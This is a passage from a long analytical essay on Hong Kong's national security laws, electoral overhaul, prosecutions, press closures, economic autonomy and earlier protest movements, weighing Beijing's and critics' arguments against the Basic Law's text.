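The table understates the change, because nearly all voters without another functional vote could vote for five of the old functional seats. The Election Committee, which also selects the Chief Executive, has 1,500 members, and the overhaul removed the 117 seats that elected district councillors had held on it. An opposition that won every directly elected seat would now hold 22 per cent of the Legislative Council.

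Candidates also need nominations from all five sectors of the Election Committee, most of whose members support Beijing. The police national security department then examines them, the security committee gives an opinion, and a review committee of officials and government appointees decides whether they may stand. A candidate rejected on the security committee's opinion cannot challenge the decision in court.

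### The Security Ordinance

The council elected under these rules passed the Security Ordinance on 19 March 2024 by 89 votes to none, 11 days after the government introduced it. A public consultation earlier in the year had lasted about a month.

The Ordinance covers treason, insurrection, sabotage, espionage, state secrets and external interference. It raised the maximum sentence for sedition from two years to seven, or ten if the offender worked with an external force. With a court's approval, police can hold a suspect without charge for up to 14 days beyond the usual 48 hours and restrict the suspect's access to lawyers.

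Section 110 of the Ordinance lets the Chief Executive and the Executive Council (the cabinet) make further security rules. Legislators can review, amend or repeal these rules only after they have taken effect, a procedure known as negative vetting.

### The rules of 2025 and 2026

The Hong Kong government used section 110 in May 2025 to support the Security Office. *Safeguarding National Security (Office for Safeguarding National Security)* (2025), a government regulation, makes it an offence to obstruct the Office, impersonate its staff or forge its documents. The government also declared the Office's premises prohibited places (*Making of subsidiary legislation under Safeguarding National Security Ordinance*). It approved both measures on 13 May, and a Legislative Council subcommittee finished examining them two days later, according to *Nat'l security laws ensure certainty* (2025), a government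 news report.

Legislators had even less to do with the rules of March 2026. The Chief Executive made them together with the security committee, under Article 43 of the National Security Law, and they took effect on 23 March. The council received the text the next day, "for information". The government's paper, *2026 Implementation Rules for Amending the Implementation Rules for Article 43* (2026), sets out what changed:

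- **Passwords.** Police searching a device for evidence can demand its password from a suspect, its owner, anyone who has used it or anyone who knows the password. Refusing without a reasonable excuse carries up to a year in prison, and false information up to three. Police normally need a magistrate's warrant for the search but can act without one if getting it is not reasonably practicable.
- **Property.** If someone receives ten years or more for a security offence and has used their property to finance it, or a court reasonably suspects that they intend to finance another, the court must confiscate everything the authorities have already frozen, unless this would be "plainly disproportionate".
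- **Imports.** Customs officers can seize articles they reasonably suspect of having a seditious intention. If nobody objects within 60 days, the government keeps them.

People cannot refuse to give a password on the ground that it might incriminate them. Prosecutors usually cannot use a suspect's knowledge of the password as evidence, but they can use whatever police find on the device. The Hong Kong government cites similar powers in Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Ireland and Singapore. The penalty for refusing is lighter in Hong Kong than in British national security cases, where it can be five years in prison.

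In March 2025, the Court of Final Appeal quashed the convictions of three organisers of the Tiananmen vigil, who had refused a police demand for information made on the basis that their group was a foreign agent. The judges held that prosecutors had to prove that the group was a foreign agent, and that defendants could challenge the demand at their trial. The government responded with a less noticed change to the rules. It is now enough that the police chief reasonably believes a group is a foreign agent. Anyone who wants to challenge a demand must apply to a court beforehand, and prosecutors no longer have to prove at trial that it was lawful. The advance challenge is a genuine safeguard, and the three organisers kept their victory, but the next group to receive such a demand cannot use their defence. This time, the government did not need an interpretation from Beijing to change the law.

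### A certificate from the Chief Executive

The Hong Kong government proposed the *Safeguarding National Security (Procedural Matters) Regulation* to legislators on 8 June 2026, and it took effect the next day. The gazetted text allows the Chief Executive to certify that an act in any criminal case involves national security. The offence then counts as a national security offence for that case, even if the act or the prosecution came before the 2020 law. Nobody may question the certificate in court.

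The executive's power to decide whether an act involves national security grew in stages. In 2020 the National Security Law required courts to get a binding certificate from the Chief Executive whenever that question arose in a case. In 2022 the Standing Committee's interpretation allowed the security committee to decide the question when a court had not requested a certificate. In 2024 the Ordinance let the Chief Executive issue a certificate without a court's request, even before a prosecution began. The 2026 regulation made that certificate enough to bring a whole case under the national security rules.

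For a defendant, this means longer detention, stricter bail and a judge from the Chief Executive's list. Prisoners also lose the usual one-third reduction in sentence for good behaviour, according to *New Hong Kong law allows national security procedures to extend* (Cheng, 2026). On a nine-year sentence, that is three more years in prison. Under Article 39 of the National Security Law, the law applies to conviction and punishment only for acts committed after it took effect. The government can argue that, under Article 41, carrying out a sentence counts as procedure, but the prisoner would still serve the extra three years.

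The government's *Legislative Council Brief* (2026) says that the regulation creates no new crime, penalty or enforcement power. It says that existing law already covered other offences that endanger national security, and that the regulation only clarifies how to identify them. The Court of Final Appeal had accepted in 2021 that such offences exist outside the National Security Law. But the Ordinance refers to offences "endangering" national security, while the certificate states only that an act "involves" it. The brief argues that deciding whether an offence endangers national security requires deciding whether the act involves it. That may be so, but finding that an act involves national security does not establish that the offence endangers it. For example, a thief who steals a laptop without knowing that it belongs to the Security Office has arguably done something that involves national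 security, without meaning to endanger it.

Hong Kong Watch (2026) condemns the regulation as an expansion of executive power in *New Chief Executive certification powers represent a grave assault*. Maurellet (2026), who chairs the city's Bar Association, is milder in *Power of Hong Kong's new national security regulation must be prudently deployed*. Maurellet accepts that governments in many common law countries make some security decisions themselves because of secrecy or urgency, but says the effect on older cases should weigh heavily in any decision to use the power. Cheng (2026) reports in *John Lee vows 'prudent' use of power to define national security offences* that the Chief Executive, John Lee, promised to use the power prudently and justified it by citing state-backed threats and sensitive information. A legislative subcommittee finished its scrutiny of the regulation in about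 two hours, according to the South China Morning Post.

### The case for Beijing's intervention

Nearly all national governments keep control of national security. Scotland has its own parliament and courts, but only the British Parliament can legislate on treason, espionage and official secrets there. Beijing had offered Hong Kong more autonomy than this by letting it write its own security laws, and Hong Kong had failed to do so for 23 years. Beijing had not been especially impatient either. Chen notes that it let electoral reform go ahead under Donald Tsang, Chief Executive from 2005 to 2012, without insisting on a security law first.

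The drafting history also supports Beijing's position. A 1987 draft of the Basic Law would have let Beijing apply national laws on "national unity and territorial integrity" in Hong Kong, while a separate article required the city to pass a law of its own. Chen concludes that both governments can legislate on security. On this view, Article 23 required Hong Kong to legislate, and Beijing kept the power to act if Hong Kong did not.

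During the unrest of 2019, some protesters attacked police and opponents, damaged railway stations and broke into the legislature. Any government would have responded. Chen argues that the unrest also made it politically impossible to pass a security law locally. Beijing could have declared an emergency or applied the mainland's much broader security laws, but it wrote a narrower law for Hong Kong and left most trials to the city's courts. The law also includes promises to respect human rights and the presumption of innocence. The Hong Kong government calls the law a "watershed moment" in the move from chaos to order, according to Xinhua's *National security law in Hong Kong provides solid institutional safeguards* (2026).

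This is a strong argument for having a security law and a reasonable one for Beijing writing it, but it is weaker evidence that the local legislature could not have passed one. On 4 June 2020, a week after the Congress's decision, the legislature passed a contested law against insulting the national anthem by 41 votes to 1. The government had the votes, though a security bill would probably have met far more resistance on the streets.

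The argument also does not explain the secrecy. Human Rights in China, a campaign group, objects that Beijing held no public consultation and that residents first saw the text when it took effect. Beijing would have lost little by publishing a draft for even two weeks in June, since the council had no vote on it. The group also raises questions about the law's reach abroad, the meaning of "collusion" and whether the law complies with the human rights covenant that applies in Hong Kong.

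The Hong Kong Bar Association's more basic objection was that Article 23 puts security laws within the city's autonomy, so Annex III cannot cover them. The Department of Justice replied that Article 23 does not stop Beijing from legislating as well.

Wang Zhenmin, a mainland law professor and former official, said in July 2026 that Hong Kong's security laws were less stringent than those of the United States and Britain (Cheng 2026). That is true of some powers, such as the password rule. But British courts can review a minister's security decisions, even if they usually defer to the minister. Wang also said that Hong Kong could never "put a full stop" on improving these laws, but the emergency of 2019 does not justify revising them indefinitely.

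### Which steps broke the text

In this table, "broke" means that Beijing or the Hong Kong government did something the Basic Law's text appears to forbid, or skipped a procedure it requires.

| Step | Basis for it | Wording against it | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the National Security Law to Annex III, 2020 | Article 18 lets Beijing add laws on matters outside the city's autonomy | Article 23: Hong Kong legislates "on its own" | Reserved power, disputed scope |
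| Security Office's immunity | The Congress's decision of May 2020 | Article 22: central government offices in the city must obey its laws | Kept the duty but removed local enforcement |
| Trials on the mainland | The same decision | Article 19: local courts have jurisdiction over all cases in the city, with limited exceptions | Broke it |
| Extending the legislature's term, 2020 | Standing Committee decision | Article 69: four years | Broke it, for a stated public health reason |
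| Removing four legislators, 2020 | Standing Committee decision | Article 79: grounds and procedure for removal | Broke it |
| New election rules, 2021 | Decision of the full Congress | Annexes: changes need two-thirds of the council | Broke it |
| Security Ordinance, 2024 | Article 23 | None on procedure | Used the power as written |
| Rules of 2025 and March 2026 | Powers in the Ordinance and the National Security Law | None on procedure | Used delegated powers |
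| Certificate rule, June 2026 | The same, plus the 2022 interpretation | Article 35: residents may sue the executive | Disputed |

The clearest conflict is over mainland trials, because they also bring in mainland criminal procedure. The National Security Law gives legal force in Hong Kong to orders that investigators issue under the mainland's Criminal Procedure Law, even though that law is not listed in Annex III of the Basic Law.

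Beijing responds to most of these points by arguing that China's constitution lets the National People's Congress decide what systems a special administrative region will have, so its later decisions can supplement the Basic Law it passed in 1990. That is a serious argument within the mainland's legal system, but like the appeal to parliamentary supremacy, it implies that the Basic Law's written limits never bound the Congress.

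The clear breaks all date from 2020 and 2021, when Hong Kong still had an organised opposition that could win seats. After that, Beijing no longer had to bypass the city's institutions. The council elected under the 2021 electoral rules passed the Ordinance unanimously, and the Ordinance allowed the Chief Executive to make rules that took effect before legislators examined them.

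## Outcomes since 2020: prosecutions, elections, commerce and private rights

The security laws and the 2021 election rules gave officials wide powers over politics but left most of the city's commercial law unchanged. After six years, some of the results can be counted.

### Arrests and convictions

By early April 2026, police had arrested 394 people on suspicion of endangering national security. Prosecutors had charged 208 of them, and courts had convicted 180. These figures come from China's Ministry of State Security, as reported by the news agency 香港中通社 in *香港國安法公佈實施6年以來394人涉危害國安被捕* (2026). They include sedition and other local offences as well as the four crimes in the National Security Law. The UK Foreign Office's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2026) gives totals of 332 arrests and at least 165 convictions by June 2025, so police were still making about six arrests a month.

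Courts had convicted 87 per cent of the people charged. The other 28 include defendants still waiting for trial, so the conviction rate in finished cases is higher. Complete acquittals are rare. In the best-known examples, the court acquitted two of the 47 democrats, and prosecutors appealed against one of those acquittals.

Nearly half of the people arrested had not been charged. The gap between arrests and charges is wider under the Security Ordinance, with at least 40 arrests and ten people charged by the end of 2025. People released without charge may still have spent months without a phone or a passport.

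The totals leave out bail and time in custody, which matter a great deal under a law that makes bail the exception. The largest cases give some idea of the wait:

| Defendants | In custody from | Trial opened | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 democrats | February 2021 (most of them) | February 2023 | 45 people, four to ten years, November 2024 |
| Jimmy Lai | December 2020 | December 2023 | 20 years, February 2026 |
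| Tiananmen vigil organisers | September 2021 | January 2026 | Five to seven years, September 2026 |

Lai was also serving sentences for other offences during part of his wait. In the vigil case, the shortest sentence was only two months longer than the time since the organisers were first taken into custody.

### The primary, the newspaper and the vigil

Forty-five of the 47 democrats went to prison over an election plan. In July 2020 the opposition held an unofficial primary to choose its candidates for the Legislative Council, and more than 600,000 residents voted. The organisers hoped to win a majority and then reject the government's budget until the Chief Executive resigned. Under the Basic Law, the Chief Executive may dissolve the council if it refuses the budget, and must resign if the newly elected council refuses the same budget. Benny Tai, the law professor who had written about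 the Basic Law as a "constitutional game", was the plan's main author.

Prosecutors charged the 47 with conspiracy to commit subversion. Thirty-one pleaded guilty, and three judges sitting without a jury convicted 14 of the other 16. The judges held that legislators would abuse their powers by vetoing budgets regardless of merit, and that this counted as "unlawful means" even though the plan involved no violence. Tai received the longest sentence, ten years.

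The prosecution had a point, because the organisers openly wanted to paralyse the government, and Tai had written about provoking a crisis that would bring in foreign sanctions. But oppositions in many countries vote down budgets to force a government out, and the drafters of the Basic Law had foreseen the tactic and provided for a new election as the remedy. The defendants' plan never reached a budget vote. Fourteen of the defendants had finished their sentences by the end of 2025. Another, Andrew Chiu, who had testified against the others, became the first national security prisoner to win early release. The Court of Final Appeal has yet to hear the appeals of the 11 who won permission to challenge their convictions.

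Joshua Wong, who became famous as a teenage protest leader, was serving four years and eight months in the same case when prosecutors charged him with conspiring to seek foreign sanctions. He pleaded guilty and received another ten years in November 2026 (Lau, 2026, *Hong Kong democracy campaigner Joshua Wong handed another 10 years in jail*). The security secretary, Chris Tang, said Wong had been given enough time to consider a defence and pleaded guilty because the evidence was overwhelming, according to the Hong Kong government's news service.

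Lai's trial took 156 days. The three judges delivered an 855-page judgment on 15 December 2025, convicting him of two conspiracies to collude with foreign forces and one to publish seditious material. They found that 17 of the 161 *Apple Daily* articles prosecutors submitted were seditious. Most of his open campaigning for sanctions came before the National Security Law. The law does not apply to earlier acts, and the judges said they treated that period only as background. They found that Lai kept asking for sanctions afterwards in more "indirect, implicit and subtle" language. They held that this was enough for the crime, whether or not any government imposed sanctions.

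The judges also wrote that Lai was not on trial for his political views. That may accurately describe their reasoning, and the evidence included messages about lobbying abroad as well as newspaper articles. But if a subtle or implied request is a crime, an editor who wants to criticise Beijing to foreign readers has no clear way to know what is legal.

Lai's 20-year sentence is the heaviest so far under the law, according to *'It is a Death Sentence'* (Khan, 2026). His son Sebastien told Khan that Lai, who is 78, had spent more than 2,000 days in solitary confinement in a cell without natural light, and might have two or three years left to live. The Hong Kong government says that his medical care is adequate and that he has chosen not to appeal. Prosecutors also want to confiscate $15.71 million of his assets. Lai's lawyer argued that this would be an extra punishment that the law does not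 allow, and the judges have postponed their ruling by up to six months (The News International, *Jimmy Lai asset seizure gets postponed*, 2026).

The third large case concerned the Hong Kong Alliance, which held the city's annual vigil for the dead of Tiananmen Square for three decades. One of its leaders, the barrister Chow Hang-tung, was among the three organisers who won in the Court of Final Appeal in March 2025. In August 2026 a lower court convicted Chow and Lee Cheuk-yan, who had both pleaded not guilty, of inciting subversion, according to Associated Press' *Two organizers of Hong Kong’s Tiananmen vigils convicted in national security case* (2026). Albert Ho, the third defendant, had pleaded guilty.

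For more than twenty years under Chinese rule, the Alliance had publicly and legally called for an end to one-party rule in China. Tang said its aim was to overthrow the Communist Party's constitutional leadership, and the court's reasons for severity included the defendants' influence and the 14 months over which they had acted, according to 香港中通社. Beijing's Security Office said the verdict showed the spirit of the rule of law, Chen (2026) reported in *‘Hong Kong Alliance’ found guilty of inciting subversion* for the state-run *Global Times*. This case probably shows more clearly than any other how much the limits on speech have moved.

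### After the Tai Po fire

On 26 November 2025 a fire spread through several apartment blocks under renovation in Tai Po district, killing at least 168 people. Police arrested at least 16 people over the fire, for offences including manslaughter and corruption. A university student started an online petition for an independent commission of inquiry, and about 14,000 people signed it. He also handed out flyers near a railway station, and three days after the fire began, police arrested him for alleged sedition. Three more sedition arrests followed within days, and the Security Office warned the public not to use the disaster to disrupt Hong Kong.

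On 2 December, three days after police arrested the petitioner, the Chief Executive announced an independent review committee led by a judge. This met only part of the petition's request, because a review committee has weaker powers than a statutory commission of inquiry, which can compel witnesses. The petition concerned building safety, a subject on which Hong Kong residents had freely criticised their government since colonial times. It did not involve independence, foreign sanctions or the Communist Party.

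### Parties, newspapers and voters

Police froze *Apple Daily*'s assets and arrested its senior staff in June 2021, and the paper closed within a week. *Stand News*, an online outlet, closed that December after a police raid, and *Citizen News* shut a few days later, citing the risk to its staff. Three pro-democracy parties also moved to disband, although no court had banned any of them. The Civic Party disbanded in 2023 and the League of Social Democrats in June 2025. In December 2025 the Democratic Party, the largest of the pro-democracy parties, voted to dissolve by 117 votes to none, with four abstentions.

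Independent news outlets still operate in the city, but with difficulty. *Hong Kong Free Press*, an English-language news site, went through a 20-month tax investigation over an alleged shortfall of HK$3,020 (about £300) and settled for HK$57,692. At least five other independent outlets faced audits at the same time. The Inland Revenue Department had said it chose the site at random. That is hard to believe when so many small newsrooms were audited at once, though nobody has shown that anyone ordered the audits for political reasons.

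Voters have also withdrawn. The table gives turnout for the seats that the public elects directly.

| Legislative Council election | Turnout | Votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 58% | 2.2 million |
| 2021 | 30% | 1.35 million |
| 2025 | 31.9% | 1.32 million |

Comparing with 2016 makes the old system look slightly better than it was, since that year's turnout was a record. But turnout had been between 44 and 58 per cent at every election from 1998 to 2016. The turnout rate rose from 2021 to 2025 only because the electoral register shrank, while the number of people voting fell by about 33,000. Around 41,000 ballots in 2025, a record 3 per cent, were invalid, even though Tang had warned that urging people to cast blank votes could be a crime.

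The government had tried hard to raise turnout, giving voters "thank-you" cards that they could exchange for shopping vouchers, museum entry and health checks. The fire cut the campaign short, which may have lowered turnout a little. The Hong Kong government says voters took part actively in a high-quality contest. There were 51 candidates for the 20 directly elected seats, none of them from the pro-democracy camp. Turnout in the Election Committee was 99.5 per cent.

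### Money and trade

The economic autonomy promised to Hong Kong appears largely intact, unlike the political autonomy. The Hong Kong dollar still trades between 7.75 and 7.85 to the US dollar, and the city's own monetary authority maintains that band with foreign reserves of $427.9 billion, over five times the currency in circulation. Hong Kong has no capital or exchange controls. It sets its own budget and taxes, runs its own customs territory and has its own seat at the World Trade Organization.

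The UK Foreign Office reports that Hong Kong's courts handle civil, commercial and ordinary criminal cases as they did before, with no evidence of executive interference. This finding deserves some weight because the British government considers China to be in continuing breach of the Joint Declaration and has good reason to report any interference it sees. *UK Foreign Office publishes latest six-monthly report on Hong Kong*, from the campaign group Hong Kong Watch, calls it concerning that Britain also still finds a high degree of autonomy in economic, monetary and financial affairs.

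Fundraising through initial public offerings in Hong Kong fell sharply and then recovered. Companies raised about HK$400 billion in 2020, the year of the National Security Law. They raised about HK$46 billion in 2023 and roughly HK$285 billion in 2025, when the city ranked first in the world, according to the accounting firm KPMG. The government says it still ranked first in 2026.

Both sides have tried to interpret such figures politically. Beijing's Ministry of State Security describes security as a "booster" for the economy, 香港中通社 reports. The foreword to the UK Foreign Office's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2025) describes political and economic autonomy together as key to the city's prosperity. The law was in force through both the slump and the boom, so it cannot be the main explanation for either. Interest rates, Beijing's campaign against its own technology companies and the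 mainland property crisis all changed over the same years.

Share prices around the law's announcement are little better as evidence. Beijing's plan became public on the evening of 21 May 2020, and the next day the Hang Seng index, which tracks the city's largest listed companies, fell 5.6 per cent, its largest one-day fall in almost five years. By the end of June, when the law took effect, the index had risen back above its pre-announcement level. The fall is suggestive, but on 22 May China's premier also dropped the country's annual growth target for the first time in decades, which would have hurt the same shares. The index also consists largely of mainland companies, whose profits depend very little on Hong Kong's politics.

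A sound study would compare the share prices of companies that depend on Hong Kong's courts and customers with those of mainland companies listed in the same market, on days when the only large news was about the law. Even that would measure only investors' expectations about profits.

Money also flowed into Hong Kong in 2020. Between April and October the monetary authority had to sell more than HK$380 billion to stop the currency from rising above its band. Large share sales and relatively high local interest rates drew in much of that money. The inflow at least rules out a general flight of capital. In the worked game, *a* stood for what Beijing earns each year after overriding its promise. The inflow of 2020 and the listings of 2025 suggest that *a* was high, as investors kept using the city after its politics changed. The figures cannot show how much more business Hong Kong might have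 had without that change.

### Private rights and a government defeat

Courts have also continued to expand some personal rights. In September 2023 the Court of Final Appeal held that the government had to create a legal framework for recognising same-sex couples within two years. Jimmy Sham, who brought the case, was in jail at the time, awaiting the outcome of his trial as one of the 47 democrats. In November 2024 the same court confirmed the housing and inheritance rights of married same-sex couples, one week after judges sentenced Sham and 44 others for subversion.

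Lower courts have ruled similarly. In July 2025 the High Court ruled that transgender people may use public toilets that match their gender, and the government has appealed. In September the court ruled for two women after the government had refused to list both as parents on their son's birth certificate.

The government tried to obey the 2023 ruling with a modest partnership bill, and the Chief Executive, John Lee, told legislators that failing to comply with the court would violate the rule of law. Legislators rejected the bill by 71 votes to 14 on 10 September 2025. It was the first government bill to fail since Beijing remade the legislature in 2021. Members who voted against it said the vote proved they were not "rubber stamps".

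The legislators were right that nobody had forced their vote. Beijing's office for Hong Kong affairs only called the subject complex and asked people not to politicise it. The vote slightly complicates the account in Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong* (2026), which describes the city's government as answering to Party leadership instead of its people. On this bill, legislators did not answer to the Chief Executive or, as far as was visible, to the Party. But their independence did not help same-sex couples, whose partnerships Hong Kong still did not recognise at the end of 2025. The deadline set by the city's highest court had passed that October, and its judgment had gone unenforced without any action by Beijing.

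### Rankings

International rankings give sharply different pictures of Hong Kong because they measure different things.

| Index | Hong Kong's place | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser Institute, economic freedom, 2025 | 1st of 165 | Published data and surveys from 2023 on government size, law, money, trade and regulation |
| World Justice Project, rule of law, 2025 | 24th of 143 | Surveys of households and legal experts, averaged over eight factors |
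| World Justice Project, fundamental rights only | 67th (62nd in 2024) | One of those eight factors |
| Reporters Without Borders, press freedom, 2025 | 140th of 180 (80th in 2021) | Expert questionnaire and a count of abuses |
| Hong Kong Journalists Association, 2025 | 28.9 out of 100 | Survey of local journalists |

The rule-of-law ranking averages several scores, and Hong Kong does well on order, absence of corruption and civil justice, so a fall in fundamental rights hardly changes its total. Hong Kong's drop from 80th in the Reporters Without Borders ranking may be partly due to a change of method in 2022. The Fraser data are from 2023, before the Security Ordinance.

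The Hong Kong government objects to the press index in particular, saying that Reporters Without Borders gets most of its money from the European Union, the US State Department and European governments, and that its rankings lack credibility (HKSAR Government, 2026). That funding is a fair reason to examine the method, but in its statement the government identified no error in the scoring. Local journalists surveyed separately also gave the city a low score. That score had risen 3.9 points from its lowest level, which their association attributed to journalists getting used to the new conditions.

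The same government regularly cites the Fraser ranking as a product of the stability it says the security laws brought. But the Fraser report records a steady fall in the city's score and attributes lower scores for regulation and for legal and property rights to the 2020 law. Hong Kong still came first because its score had started so high.

### What a low number of arrests can mean

The HKSAR Government argues that its laws affect a tiny minority, and 394 people is a small number in a city of seven and a half million. It also points out that British police had arrested nearly 4,000 people under security and counter-terrorism laws by June 2026, about 15 times as many as in the same period a year before. Hong Kong police made 69 security arrests in 2025, and Britain has roughly nine times Hong Kong's population, so on this measure Britain arrests far more people per head.

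The comparison is worth taking seriously, and many British lawyers have criticised those arrests. Most were of demonstrators who supported a banned group, Palestine Action. They generally faced months in prison at most, and the group's co-founder was able to challenge the ban in court. More importantly, thousands of people in Britain expected arrest and protested anyway. The number of arrests, like the number of Beijing's interpretations, depends partly on how many people are willing to take the risk.

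If 10,000 people a year are willing to hand out critical flyers and police arrest 70 of them, each faces a 0.7 per cent risk of arrest. If fear then reduces the 10,000 to 700 and police still arrest 70, the risk rises to 10 per cent. If only 70 people remain and police arrest seven, the risk is still 10 per cent, but arrests have fallen by nine-tenths, which a newspaper could report as restraint by the authorities.

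Evidence about what people stopped doing is therefore more useful than the arrest count. Local journalists gave self-censorship 1.8 out of 10 in their 2025 survey, the worst score for any item, and most of them attributed it to fear of the consequences or of offending the authorities. The same association published a statement regretting Lai's conviction, then took it down after the government condemned it, which would not appear in any arrest statistic. Hong Kong saw no large demonstration in the second half of 2025. By October of that year, the authorities had banned at least 13 films on security grounds and required cuts to about 50 more, according to the newspaper *Ming Pao*. These figures exclude films that directors decided not to make, which nobody can count.

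Some of the decline in protest surely has other causes. The pandemic ended the 2019 protests before the law took effect, many activists have left, and many residents were tired of violence and glad to see order return. Surveys and experiments can distinguish residents' motives better than police figures.

Officials do not take calm as proof that residents are content. In December 2026 the Security Bureau said that order was stable and business conditions good, but that "soft resistance" was still common and that people were using disasters to stir up hatred, according to 香港中通社. On this reasoning, calm is evidence that the security laws work and each new case is evidence that the city still needs them, so it is hard to imagine what result would lead the bureau to recommend relaxing them.

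### Does autonomy last where Beijing gains from it?

The simplest summary is that Beijing kept the parts of Hong Kong's autonomy it profits from and removed the parts that threatened it. As with the zone of tolerance, testing this requires evidence of what Beijing valued that is independent of what survived. Beijing's own plans provide some. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for strengthening Hong Kong as a centre of finance, shipping and trade. Officials had said similar things for decades, but had never described opposition parties or *Apple Daily* as assets.

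| Area | Beijing's apparent interest | Outcome | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency, capital flows, listings | Strong gain | Kept | Yes |
| Commercial courts | Strong gain | Kept | Yes |
| Contested elections, critical newspapers | Threat | Lost | Yes |
| Rights of same-sex couples and transgender people | Little either way | Courts and legislators decide | Only partly |
| Acquittals of government opponents | Mild loss | Some continue | No |
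| A Hong Kong company's freedom to sell its ports | Gain from leaving it alone | Beijing intervened | No |

The rulings on couples and gender suggest that Hong Kong can keep its autonomy where Beijing is indifferent, as well as where Beijing profits from it. Beijing earns nothing from these rulings, which go further than mainland law. Religion may be another area of indifference. Hong Kong's Catholic bishop, Cardinal Stephen Chow, said in 2025 that there was no religious persecution as such in the city, although new prison rules let the authorities keep chaplains away from inmates on security grounds.

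The acquittals are harder to explain, because they show that the courts do not always rule against opponents of the government. In February 2026, the month Lai was sentenced to 20 years, the Court of Appeal overturned his separate fraud conviction, ruling that breaking the terms of an office lease was not a crime on the facts of the case. In September 2025, after a 160-day trial under an anti-terrorism law, a jury cleared seven people of conspiring to plant bombs during the 2019 protests, though it convicted three of them of a lesser bombing offence. In November 2025, a judge acquitted the former legislator Lam Cheuk-ting of misconduct and questioned the credibility of two pro-Beijing witnesses.

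The three verdicts did Beijing little harm, since Lai and Lam stayed in prison on national security convictions. In response to the bombing verdict, a national security police superintendent said that similar cases in future would proceed under national security legislation, which allows trials without a jury.

The clearest exception is CK Hutchison's attempt to sell its overseas ports. In March 2025 the Hong Kong conglomerate announced plans to sell dozens of ports, including two at the Panama Canal, to a group led by the American investment firm BlackRock. None of the ports was in Hong Kong or on the mainland. Mainland regulators still insisted on reviewing the sale, so Beijing was evidently weighing more than the city's reputation as a place where owners can do what they like with their property. Bloomberg reported that by July COSCO, a Chinese state shipping company, was seeking to join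 the buyers with veto rights or equivalent powers. The ports were still unsold at the end of 2025.

Beijing evidently thought control of the ports mattered more than the damage to that reputation. Commerce does have real protection, but Beijing can reassess whether to maintain it for each company and each deal. CK Hutchison's owners had no court in Hong Kong that could stop the mainland regulators from intervening.

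## Residents: protest, experiments, polls and emigration

Residents who thought the government was breaking the Basic Law could neither vote the Chief Executive out nor ask a court to overrule Beijing. From 2003 to 2019 they repeatedly protested in the streets instead, and several of those protests succeeded.

### Popular constitutionalism

Ip calls this "popular constitutionalism", in which large numbers of people act together on a shared reading of the constitution to resist what they see as an abuse of power. In democracies, voters and legislators help decide what a constitution means alongside the courts. Marching was the main way for Hong Kong's residents to take part, because they could directly elect only half of their legislature and the Basic Law gives them no explicit role in constitutional reform, as *Reconstitutionalizing politics in the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region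 of China* points out.

For protest to stop a government proposal, many residents must first agree that the proposal conflicts with the Basic Law, which is the kind of coordination Weingast describes. Enough of them must then march to show officials, and each other, how widespread the objection is. Finally, the government must decide that backing down would hurt it less than pressing on. Residents do not need to agree on every article. In 2003, for example, they could hardly object to having a security law, because Article 23 requires one. They argued instead that the bill threatened freedoms that other articles protect.

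Ip credited residents with stopping the Chief Executive from using the full powers of the office and with winning concessions on electoral reform that China would not otherwise have made. He warned that the conditions that made this possible were specific to Hong Kong and might not survive rising tension with Beijing. His article came out in July 2014, two months before the street occupations began.

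### Four confrontations

The table lists the largest march of each year. The 2012 and 2014 figures are for the annual march on 1 July, the anniversary of the transfer. That march usually combined several causes.

| Year | Main dispute | Organisers' estimate | Police estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | National security bill | 500,000 | 350,000 | Government shelved the bill |
| 2012 | Compulsory "national education" in schools | 400,000 | 63,000 | Government dropped the requirement |
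| 2014 | Free nomination of candidates for Chief Executive | 510,000 | 98,600 | No concession |
| 2019 | Bill allowing extradition to the mainland | Nearly 2 million | 338,000 | Government withdrew the bill; Beijing passed the National Security Law |

Both sides had a reason to distort these numbers. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that independent estimates of the July marches have consistently fallen between the two sides' figures. The University of Hong Kong's pollsters estimated that 462,000 people joined the 2003 march.

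The 2003 march split the government's allies. Five days later James Tien, who led the pro-business Liberal Party, resigned from the cabinet, and without his party's votes the bill could not pass. The former legislator Margaret Ng wrote in 2018 that Hong Kong would already have had an Article 23 law if half a million people had not marched.

The 2012 dispute was over a new school subject that critics called brainwashing. Later events seem more important to its withdrawal than the July march, which Cantoni and colleagues credit. At the end of August, a student group led by the 15-year-old Joshua Wong began an occupation outside the government's headquarters. On 8 September, the day before a Legislative Council election, the Chief Executive let schools decide whether to teach the subject.

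In 2014 residents occupied major roads for 79 days, asking Beijing to reverse a decision of the Standing Committee. They got no concessions, but Chopra notes that the protests produced a new generation of activists, some of whom won seats in the legislature two years later.

The 2019 bill would have let Hong Kong send criminal suspects to mainland courts. Organisers said a million people marched against it on 9 June. Three days later, crowds surrounded the legislature and prevented a debate, and police fired tear gas and rubber bullets. The Chief Executive, Carrie Lam, suspended the bill on 15 June, but the next day's march was larger. When protesters broke into the legislature on 1 July, one of them painted on a pillar that the government had taught them peaceful marches were useless.

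Lam announced the bill's full withdrawal on 4 September. By then protesters also wanted an inquiry into the police, an amnesty, an end to official use of the word "riot" and universal suffrage. The government granted none of these demands. In *The democracy dichotomy*, Greenwood-Reeves treats the protests as counterclaims about the government's legitimacy, which fits the later demands better than a campaign against one bill. In district council elections that November, turnout reached 71 per cent and pro-democracy candidates won more than 380 of the 452 elected seats.

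### What separated the wins from the losses

Crowd size does not explain the different results of the 2012 and 2014 protests. By the police count, the 2014 march was larger, and the occupation that followed lasted much longer.

A better explanation for why some demands succeeded is who had to back down. The Hong Kong government had put forward the 2003, 2012 and 2019 proposals under its own name, so it could abandon them without Beijing publicly reversing itself. In 2014 the Standing Committee had already ruled, so a concession would have required such a reversal. The successful demands also all stopped new measures, whereas the failed ones would have required officials to give up power or submit to an investigation.

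One partial exception came in 2010, when Beijing accepted a Democratic Party proposal to let most residents vote for five new functional seats. This may be the sort of concession Ip had in mind, but the party won it by negotiating with Beijing's officials, and many other democrats condemned the deal.

Timing and allies also helped. Tien's party held the deciding votes in 2003, and in 2012 the government faced an election within a day. In these cases residents could make a policy politically risky for local politicians, who had something to lose, but they had much less to threaten Beijing with.

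### Other people's turnout

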